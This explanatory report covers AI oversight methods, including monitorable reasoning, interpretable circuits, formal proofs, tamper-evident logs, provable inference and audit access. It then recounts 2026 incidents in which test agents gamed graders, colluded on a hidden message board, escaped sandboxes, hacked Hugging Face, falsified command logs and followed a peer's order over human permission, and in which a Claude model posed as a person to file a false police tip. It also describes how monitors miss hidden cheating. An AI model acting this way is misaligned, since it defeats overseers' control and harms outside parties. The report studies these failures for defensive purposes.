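Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning. If the answer has a probability of 0.4 after each of them, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict the answer. If the probability is 0.8 after the answer's own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others, the average probability is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07.

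The method does not use any monitor's verdicts, so it does not train the model to evade a particular monitor. A model might still earn the reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning.

The researchers tried this on a small coding model that had learned to cheat silently while a monitor watched its reasoning. Before the new training, the model cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward, it cheated in 26.6% of attempts and the monitor caught 37.4% of those, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheating fell from about 851 attempts in 1,000 to 167. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded length alone until the reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught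 only 3.9% of the cheating.

Another experiment used a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. After the training, the model denied a defect in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%.

Developers shorten a model's reasoning to save money, but this also removes information that monitors need. When Anwar and colleagues compressed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, its average score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions fell from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.48. Their training then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

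The results are promising, and developers could add the method to existing training. However, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheating, and nobody knows whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. The method makes reasoning more informative about the answer, but it doesn't ensure that people can read the reasoning or that a monitor will interpret it correctly.

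### Networks with circuits people can trace

All of this concerns the text a network produces, but the network itself remains opaque. Researchers who study a finished network look for circuits, small groups of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. This is difficult in an ordinary "dense" network because each weight (the strength of one connection) can take part in many circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) warns that an explanation of a weight may fit one kind of text while the weight does something different in other text.

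Researchers can avoid much of this tangle by training a sparse network, in which they force most of the weights to be zero. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did this with small models trained on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

One of the tasks was to close a piece of quoted text. Python lets a programmer open a string with either a single or a double quotation mark, but the closing mark has to match. The researchers could trace how a sparse model gets this right:

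1. In an early layer, one artificial neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the model uses the "any quotation mark" signal to find where the string opened, and copies the "which kind" signal from there to the end of the string.
3. The model then predicts a closing mark of the same kind.

Researchers can test such an account by removing parts of the network. A circuit is sufficient if it can still do the task without the rest of the network, and necessary if the network fails at the task without the circuit. The sparse models' circuits passed both tests and were, on average, about 16 times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in dense models that predicted text about equally well. In the 2026 study of individual weights, researchers could explain many of the remaining connections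 in sparse models one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

The OpenAI researchers estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and GPT-OSS-120B has thousands of times as many. Matching quotation marks is also much simpler than deciding whether to delete a hospital's records, and the explanations became less complete for more complicated behaviour.

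A possible compromise is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The OpenAI team trained sparse models alongside existing dense models, with "bridges" that translate signals between the two. An overseer could then study a behaviour in the readable sparse model and check whether the same signals matter in the capable dense one. The bridges add a source of error, since the sparse model might reach the same answer in a different way.

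### Models that work through named concepts

People can also make a model base its decisions on concepts they have named in advance. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described this design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first estimating features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then working out the grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist who disagreed about a bone spur could correct that estimate and see how the grade changed. Written reasoning does not reliably allow this kind of correction, because editing a justification that the model wrote after reaching its answer may leave the answer unchanged.

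On the X-rays, the model did about as well as one without the bottleneck, but people had to label the features in its training images. The approach works best where experts already agree on which concepts matter. If the list leaves out something important, the model must either do worse or pass that information along another way. Later researchers found that concept models can pass along extra information because their estimates are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. Small differences in those numbers can carry information unrelated to the named concept, so a "bone spur" score might partly encode the patient's age.

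Concept models have grown much larger than sparse ones. In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers, most of them weights) that routes its predictions through tens of thousands of named concepts. It also uses many unnamed concepts that formed during training, and people have to work out afterwards what those mean. So at this scale, the design only partly avoids the problem of interpreting an opaque model.

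The great advantage of studying a finished model is that it can be done on the systems people actually use. The developer only has to provide access, and the model loses no capability. But Korbak and colleagues thought this approach would need further breakthroughs before it could be used to oversee AI agents reliably. Overseers have good explanations of small models but only partial explanations of capable ones.

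### Proving that a system stays within limits

An overseer might not need to understand a system's reasons if they could be sure of what it will never do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a family of methods meant to provide that assurance. Operators of critical infrastructure already have to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that AI at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, the developer would have to provide convincing evidence that a system is safe before using it, so regulators would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

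One approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Take an AI system that controls the drain of a water tank and tries to save energy (the example is invented). The world model assumes that up to 5 cm of water flows in each minute, and that the open drain removes 8 cm. The specification requires the level never to exceed 100 cm. A simple gate lets the AI do as it likes while the level is at or below 90 cm, and forces the drain open for the next minute if the level is higher. The proof has two cases:

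- If the level is at or below 90 cm, it can reach at most 90 + 5 = 95 cm a minute later.
- If the level is between 90 and 95 cm, the drain is open, so the level falls by at least 3 cm.

A tank that starts at or below 95 cm therefore never goes above 95 cm, whatever the AI does. Nobody needs to look inside the network, so this works equally well for an opaque model. But even if the proof contains no mistake, the tank can overflow if the world model is wrong. For example, if a storm brings in 12 cm a minute, the level can go from 90 to 102 cm.

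The main objection to the programme, made by critics such as Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people fear occur in a physical world that nobody can describe or measure completely. A water tank has only one relevant number, but to prove that a household robot will never injure anyone, its makers would need to define "injure" and model furniture, children and the ways people can be hurt.

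The proposal offers guarantees relative to a model of the world, not certainty about the world itself. The model's assumptions can be cautious, as when the tank's designers assume a range of inflows instead of predicting the exact one. The model can also include probabilities, so that the verifier proves only that harm is very unlikely. Operators can watch for observations that contradict the model and switch to a safe fallback if one appears. Engineers already rely on models in this way when they certify aircraft and bridges.

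The reply is persuasive for systems with a narrow job and a safe fallback, such as the tank. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose agent, which may have no safe state mid-task and can act in ways its world model leaves out. The tank's proof covers only water levels, so it would not stop the AI from sending its owner's password to a stranger.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was also a serious obstacle. In 2009, researchers finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years.

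Language models can now write long formal proofs, including proofs of research-level mathematics, that a computer can check. The checker is a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so people don't need to trust the AI that wrote it. Persuasive writing by an untrustworthy AI doesn't affect the checker's result, which solves a problem that every AI monitor has had so far.

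People still have to state the right thing to prove. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the AI can prove it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most people would notice this omission, but they could easily miss one in a specification hundreds of pages long, especially if an AI wrote the specification too.

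Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware works as described and did not cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in common processors that leaks secrets in this way. The proof remained valid but gave no protection against Spectre.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to make this approach practical. The programme funds work on tools for writing and checking world models and specifications, and on uses such as balancing an electricity grid. The aim is to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other agents' actions against a world model before allowing them. Now that AI can do more of the proving, the success of such a programme depends increasingly on whether people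 can write good enough world models and specifications.

### One shortcut, seen three ways

The methods differ most clearly when applied to the same problem. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a payroll program that fails its tests, and the agent instead makes the program print the answers the tests expect, as models in several of the experiments did.

| Method | What an overseer could see | What could stay hidden |
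|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A plan to print the expected answers, if the agent writes it down | A shortcut that the agent takes silently, or describes as an honest repair |
| Sparse circuits or named concepts | Internal signals showing that the expected answers, rather than the pay rules, determined the code | Signals that nobody has interpreted, or that a concept's name does not describe |
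| Proof | That the program does not calculate pay correctly for every employee | Why the agent wrote it, and any harm that the specification leaves out |

For an agent that can repair a payroll program, only written reasoning is available today, and reading it takes little effort. But by the end of Google's training run, this would have missed more than a third of such shortcuts. Readable circuits would not depend on what the agent writes, but nobody has built a sparse model that could do this repair.

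Trying to prove that the program pays everyone correctly would catch the false repair, however well the agent had disguised it, because the proof would fail. But the failure would not show whether the agent had cheated or made an honest mistake, and the company would want to know which before giving it more work.

The company would therefore learn more from using a proof and a monitor together than from either alone. Their failures are also less closely linked than those of two monitors that read the same text, because a change in how the agent writes does not affect the proof. A mistake in the instructions can still affect both. If the person who wrote the pay rules forgot overtime, the specification will leave it out, and a monitor that checks the agent's plan against the same rules will find nothing wrong.

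## What records make an AI system's conduct auditable?

Suppose the payroll repair passes every check, and three months later employees complain that the program has been underpaying their overtime. An investigator would want to know which model did the repair, what instructions and permissions it had, which commands it ran, who, if anyone, received a warning, and who approved the change. Without a record of permissions, for example, the investigator can't tell whether the agent got around a restriction or never had one.

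The log has to contain what the model actually wrote and did, because running the agent again can't be relied on to reproduce it. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that even without that randomness, results vary with technical details such as how many requests the server handles together, and one different token changes everything after it. The log also has to identify the exact version of the model, because a company can update a model without changing its name.

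Aviation investigators have long used flight recorders, which are built to survive a crash. One stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and another stores the sounds in the cockpit. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems that would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues set out to design and try such a recorder in social robots, using its data as part of a wider investigation. Investigators still need other evidence because a robot's sensors don't record what its managers knew.

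An AI agent's equivalent of sensor data is everything the model received: the user's request, the developer's hidden instructions, and the files and web pages it read. Its internal state is harder to record usefully. Written reasoning is the closest thing to a cockpit recording, but it can omit a shortcut the model took, as Google's training run showed. A record of the agent's commands is more reliable evidence of what it did than its own account.

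### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation using the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

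None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, along with the duty of human oversight, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these records to find out who confirmed a false match. The article has no such list for hiring tools, so a hiring tool's log might not show who saw a warning or who overruled a recommendation, unless technical standards require those details.

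Six months is also a short time to keep logs, because some harms take longer to discover. A rejected applicant might learn only a year later that a hiring tool had discriminated against people like them. By then, both the employer and the provider could have lawfully deleted the logs. An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system merely because it can delete files, so these duties would not cover many of the agents people now use.

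### Making changes to a log detectable

None of the three articles requires a log to be tamper-evident, that is, to let anyone checking it tell if someone has altered it. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short "fingerprint". In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and the previous fingerprint.

Take an agent that makes three payments, and a toy hash function simple enough to work by hand. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the payment, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 1, so the first fingerprint is 7 × 1 + 60 = 67. The second is the remainder of 7 × 67 + 25 = 494, which is 90. Now suppose somebody changes the first payment from £60 to £10:

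| Entry | Original payment | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £60 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | £25 | 90 | 43 |
| 3 | £90 | 13 | 88 |

The second and third payments haven't changed, but their fingerprints no longer match because each fingerprint depends on the one before it. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the alteration immediately.

With the toy function, it is easy to alter a record without detection. Changing £60 to £161 would leave the first fingerprint at 67, so the rest of the chain would not change either. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

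Even a strong hash function doesn't protect a log that an intruder can rewrite completely. The intruder could change the first payment, replace the stored fingerprints with 17, 43 and 88, and leave a consistent chain. The auditor would detect this only with a copy of the original final fingerprint, 13, stored where the intruder couldn't change it. That copy would also reveal if someone had deleted the last entry. The chain therefore lets an auditor protect a whole log by keeping one short number out of reach of the recorded system and anyone who might want to change its history.

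If the software sends the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour, an intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last copy. Sending copies more often leaves fewer entries exposed.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log, or an entry that was false from the start. An agent that writes its own log could leave out a command. Developers can reduce this risk by having software that the agent can't change execute and record its commands, and by sending the records to storage controlled by a different administrator. Sakana AI's research agent tried to edit its own time limit, and an agent with access to its log could similarly edit the log.

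### Proving which model answered

An outsider has little reason to believe a provider's own log of which model wrote a reply, because the provider could have saved money by using a cheaper model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic alternative called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which ties the provider to those weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider's computers then produce a proof that the committed weights gave the stated result. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without having the weights.

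Such a check can be much quicker than repeating the calculation because the prover represents the calculation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the checker picks one of 2⁶⁴ points at random, a false polynomial would match the true one there with a probability of at most 10⁶/2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 trillion. One random check can therefore expose a mistake anywhere in a long calculation. The prover also adds random values that hide the weights from the checker.

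*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, then proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

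*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's rate works out at about nine seconds for the same number of tokens. But a service with a million such requests a day would produce about 19 TB of proofs daily and need more than 70 times its usual computing power.

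An auditor could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of past replies. If a provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of them, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one reply from that model. This works only if the provider can't predict which replies the auditor will choose.

### What the proof leaves out

FlashProve only partly verifies that a particular model wrote a particular reply. By default, Solberg notes, each proof checks a single token, the model's most probable next token given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks whether the provider sampled tokens fairly, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as complete. The tests covered only 1,024 tokens at a time, whereas an agent's task can run to many thousands.

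The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models use rounded decimals, whose results can vary from run to run. On two sets of text, this version's most probable token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, the two versions would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand (0.932¹⁰⁰). So an honest provider could be unable to prove its replies exactly unless it served the whole-number version.

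Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol secure. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running software match exactly. A fault in the proving software might leak the weights, though it shouldn't cause a correct checker to accept a false proof.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the point where the model stops. It can prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal a closed model completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

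Song proposes leaving the provider's normal software unchanged and checking random samples of its computation, with allowance for rounding. The checks would also cover hidden instructions and reasoning. At the default settings, though, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Reducing the share that could be replaced to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving more than sixfold.

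Even a perfect proof would establish only which model produced the text. An investigator would still need the log to determine whether the text was true, whether the agent's software carried out the command, and whether anyone had approved it.

### Records and access

Records help an investigator reconstruct what a system did. To find out what it might do in other circumstances, an auditor also needs access to the system itself, and access comes in several forms:

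| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Tests of behaviour in chosen cases |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Signs of answers that the model nearly gave |
| White-box | The weights and internal signals | Stronger attacks, study of causes, and tests that retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Clues about where to look for faults |

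Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testing only a model's outputs is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. With access to the model's weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

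Information from outside the model can be just as useful. Testers who saw only the outputs of the wolf-and-husky classifier might never have thought to consider snow, but anyone who looked through the training photographs could have noticed the snow in them.

White-box methods also have limits. Researchers can explain only parts of a capable model's workings, and failing to find a fault doesn't prove that none exists. Casper and colleagues claim only that white-box access allows substantially more scrutiny. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. A clean result from a week of sending prompts is much weaker evidence than one from a team that could retrain the model and read the company's internal tests.

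By late 2026, some outsiders had much more than black-box access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had received more than a thousand transcripts of agents' work, and Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees. These arrangements depended on the companies' consent. The AI Act lets public authorities access a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient.

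Even an evaluator with access to a model might examine it thoroughly while customers receive a different one. Provable inference could help confirm that the two are the same, and Constantin reports that Anthropic sees this as one use for FlashProve.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete log of an agent's work may contain its user's emails, medical details and passwords. Keeping all of this for years would help investigators, but it would also give thieves more to steal and employers more ways to watch their staff. Pilots raised a similar objection to having their cockpit conversations made public. American law now forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing cockpit recordings, but lets it publish the relevant parts of a transcript. AI companies could likewise restrict detailed logs to investigators and release only the parts relevant to an incident.

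A company can also delete private text when its retention period ends without breaking the hash chain, provided the chain contains only each entry's fingerprint and the company stores the text separately. Anyone could still work out a short entry such as "approved" or "refused" by hashing both words and comparing the results with the fingerprint. To prevent this, the company can add a random number to each entry before hashing it, then delete that number along with the text. Investigators can no longer read what happened after the text is deleted, so deletion still has to wait until most harms are likely to have come to light.

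Companies object that white-box access could expose their model weights, which are expensive to develop and could be misused if stolen. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights, or work on the company's premises under secrecy agreements. Financial auditors already see confidential information on similar terms. Both solutions leave the company some influence over what auditors can do, so the terms would need to guarantee that auditors can run the most important tests.

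*AViD Workshop 2026* describes another approach, confidential computing, in which a chip protects data while processing it and can produce evidence of which software is running. A provider could use it to protect both its weights and its customers' data, with far less computation than a cryptographic proof requires. But Song objects that the auditor would then have to trust the chip-maker, including its secret keys and software.

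## Why did overlapping safeguards fail in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but some of its staff had seen signs since May that both barriers were failing. OpenAI paused the tests in early July but soon restarted them, and did not stop them again until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

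The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It relied mainly on security monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers.

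### The warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note, added their own, and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

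On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. Responders found the next day that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the service with a clean copy, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, the agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

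They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials inside the company's network, and staff began stopping the tests.

| Date | Who saw a warning | How they read it | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Unclear |
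| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Activity from a hacking test that could safely continue | The test, but they advised that this was unnecessary |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | A compromise of one software service | The service and, for about two days, the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | An attack by an unknown intruder | The intruder's access to Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI | The tests, and later all use of the research model |

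### Why several observers were not several loops

Before the break-in, nobody at OpenAI combined the observation, sound judgement and power to intervene that make up an oversight loop. One team saw the message board in May, more than six weeks before the attack, but the leaders of the July response did not know the board existed. The on-call staff in June knew about it and could have recommended stopping the test, but they misjudged the danger. Signs of an attack probably looked normal because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The July responders used their power to halt the tests, but they repaired the damaged service without dealing with the agents' habit of looking for ways out.

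The technical barriers were also less independent than they seemed. The barriers separating the agents from one another and from the internet both depended on the package service, and many test environments shared one login to it. Weaknesses in that service caused both barriers to fail, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Hugging Face's oversight was independent of OpenAI's: its staff watched different systems and had no reason to mistake an intrusion for part of a test. But they could protect only their own company, and the agents went on attacking OpenAI's network for days afterwards. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. It discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.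 OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the next day.

### A monitor that was not running

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and in many training runs, but had not turned them on for these evaluations. After the incident, OpenAI tested its current monitoring system on the agents' activity and concluded that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That warning would have been valuable because the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several.

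OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the hacking filters, which would have spoiled the measurement. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts people.

Other safeguards from OpenAI's public products also did well in preliminary tests. The automated reviewer that checks its coding agent's riskier actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. Using the same software and instructions as the company's customer products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

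These results may be too favourable. When OpenAI searched its old records, it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this specific behaviour. It did not report a false alarm rate. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which GPT-6 Astra is less likely to do. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, and nobody did in June.

### What OpenAI changed

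OpenAI concluded that no single control should count as fully reliable, and that each security aim needs several independent controls. In the new design, the sandbox and the surrounding computer cluster restrict network access separately, and a compromised service should not be able to loosen its own limits. OpenAI removed the package service from the research sandboxes. It also now requires monitoring the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in trial-and-error training or in evaluations.

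The most severe alerts now page OpenAI staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the new rule had covered that alert, they would have been expected to pause the test, because the alert was genuine. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers an alert.

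These changes address the misjudgement in June as well as the technical flaws. But they leave all the decisions with OpenAI, so two well-separated network barriers could still depend on the same managers to respond when one barrier fails.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

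Most of the agents were trying to pass a test that they could not pass honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answers, but the agents believed that a grader would also read their transcripts to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this grader worked.

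Believing in the grader did not make the agents behave better. They worked hard to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though apparently only in small trials. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but it may have been referring only to training.

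Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The investigators found no sign that any agent tried to warn a person, and only three to six considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job, or saw no way to do it.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of trying to warn someone, the chance that none would try would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents tended to behave alike. Both are plausible, since nearly all of them were copies of one model and could read one another's messages.

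Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third, they received a much fuller set, and they estimate that their final data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They substantially revised their findings after each return visit, so a single visit would have given a much less complete picture.

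Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately, though they found no instance of this. The finding that no agent tried to warn a person also comes from an automated search, so it is less certain than if people had read every transcript.

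OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how the company responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. As a result, the investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but almost everything known about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI.

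### Misbehaving models or a failing organisation?

Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that each group saw a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript might see odd behaviour by a model, a security tool might register suspicious network activity, and an engineer might see a faulty service. Nobody combined these signs and brought them to someone who could stop the whole evaluation. Singh, who co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, also objects to describing the agents as having "gone rogue", because this draws attention away from the company that set the conditions.

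Singh compares the July restart with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems acceptable, and that each decision to proceed made the next one easier. She called this the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI seems to have treated the repair of the package service as enough reason to resume testing, although the repair did not show that the agents would stay within their limits. Singh would give a safety team the power to refuse a restart until it had reviewed the findings of both researchers and security staff. The company would have to record its reasons for any restart so that others could examine them.

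OpenAI accepts that its response was too weak and says it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals. But it gives more attention to the models' misalignment, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not want. It found that agents cheated, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common.

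One agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this order as authorisation, in place of permission from a person, and continued.

Misalignment helps explain why the agents kept looking for ways around the barriers, but not why staff who had noticed let them carry on. Singh's account better explains why the safeguards failed, because at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board before the July restart. Even with better coordination, OpenAI would still have agents that needed only about a day to get round its repairs. Staff would have to recognise every new attempt and respond correctly each time, so OpenAI also needs to change how it trains the models.

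### Claude on real websites

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found that models including Claude Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner.

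The mistake disabled the network barrier. It also gave Claude a reason to think that its targets were not real, because its instructions described a simulation with no internet access. That belief was not the only problem, since Mythos 5 still attacked the systems when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that they were real. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model acted alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

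Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's rule gives staff up to 30 minutes to decide on a pause, whereas Anthropic's classifier stops the task before a person reviews it.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

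In the best-known of these incidents, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model posed as a person who might have information about the case.

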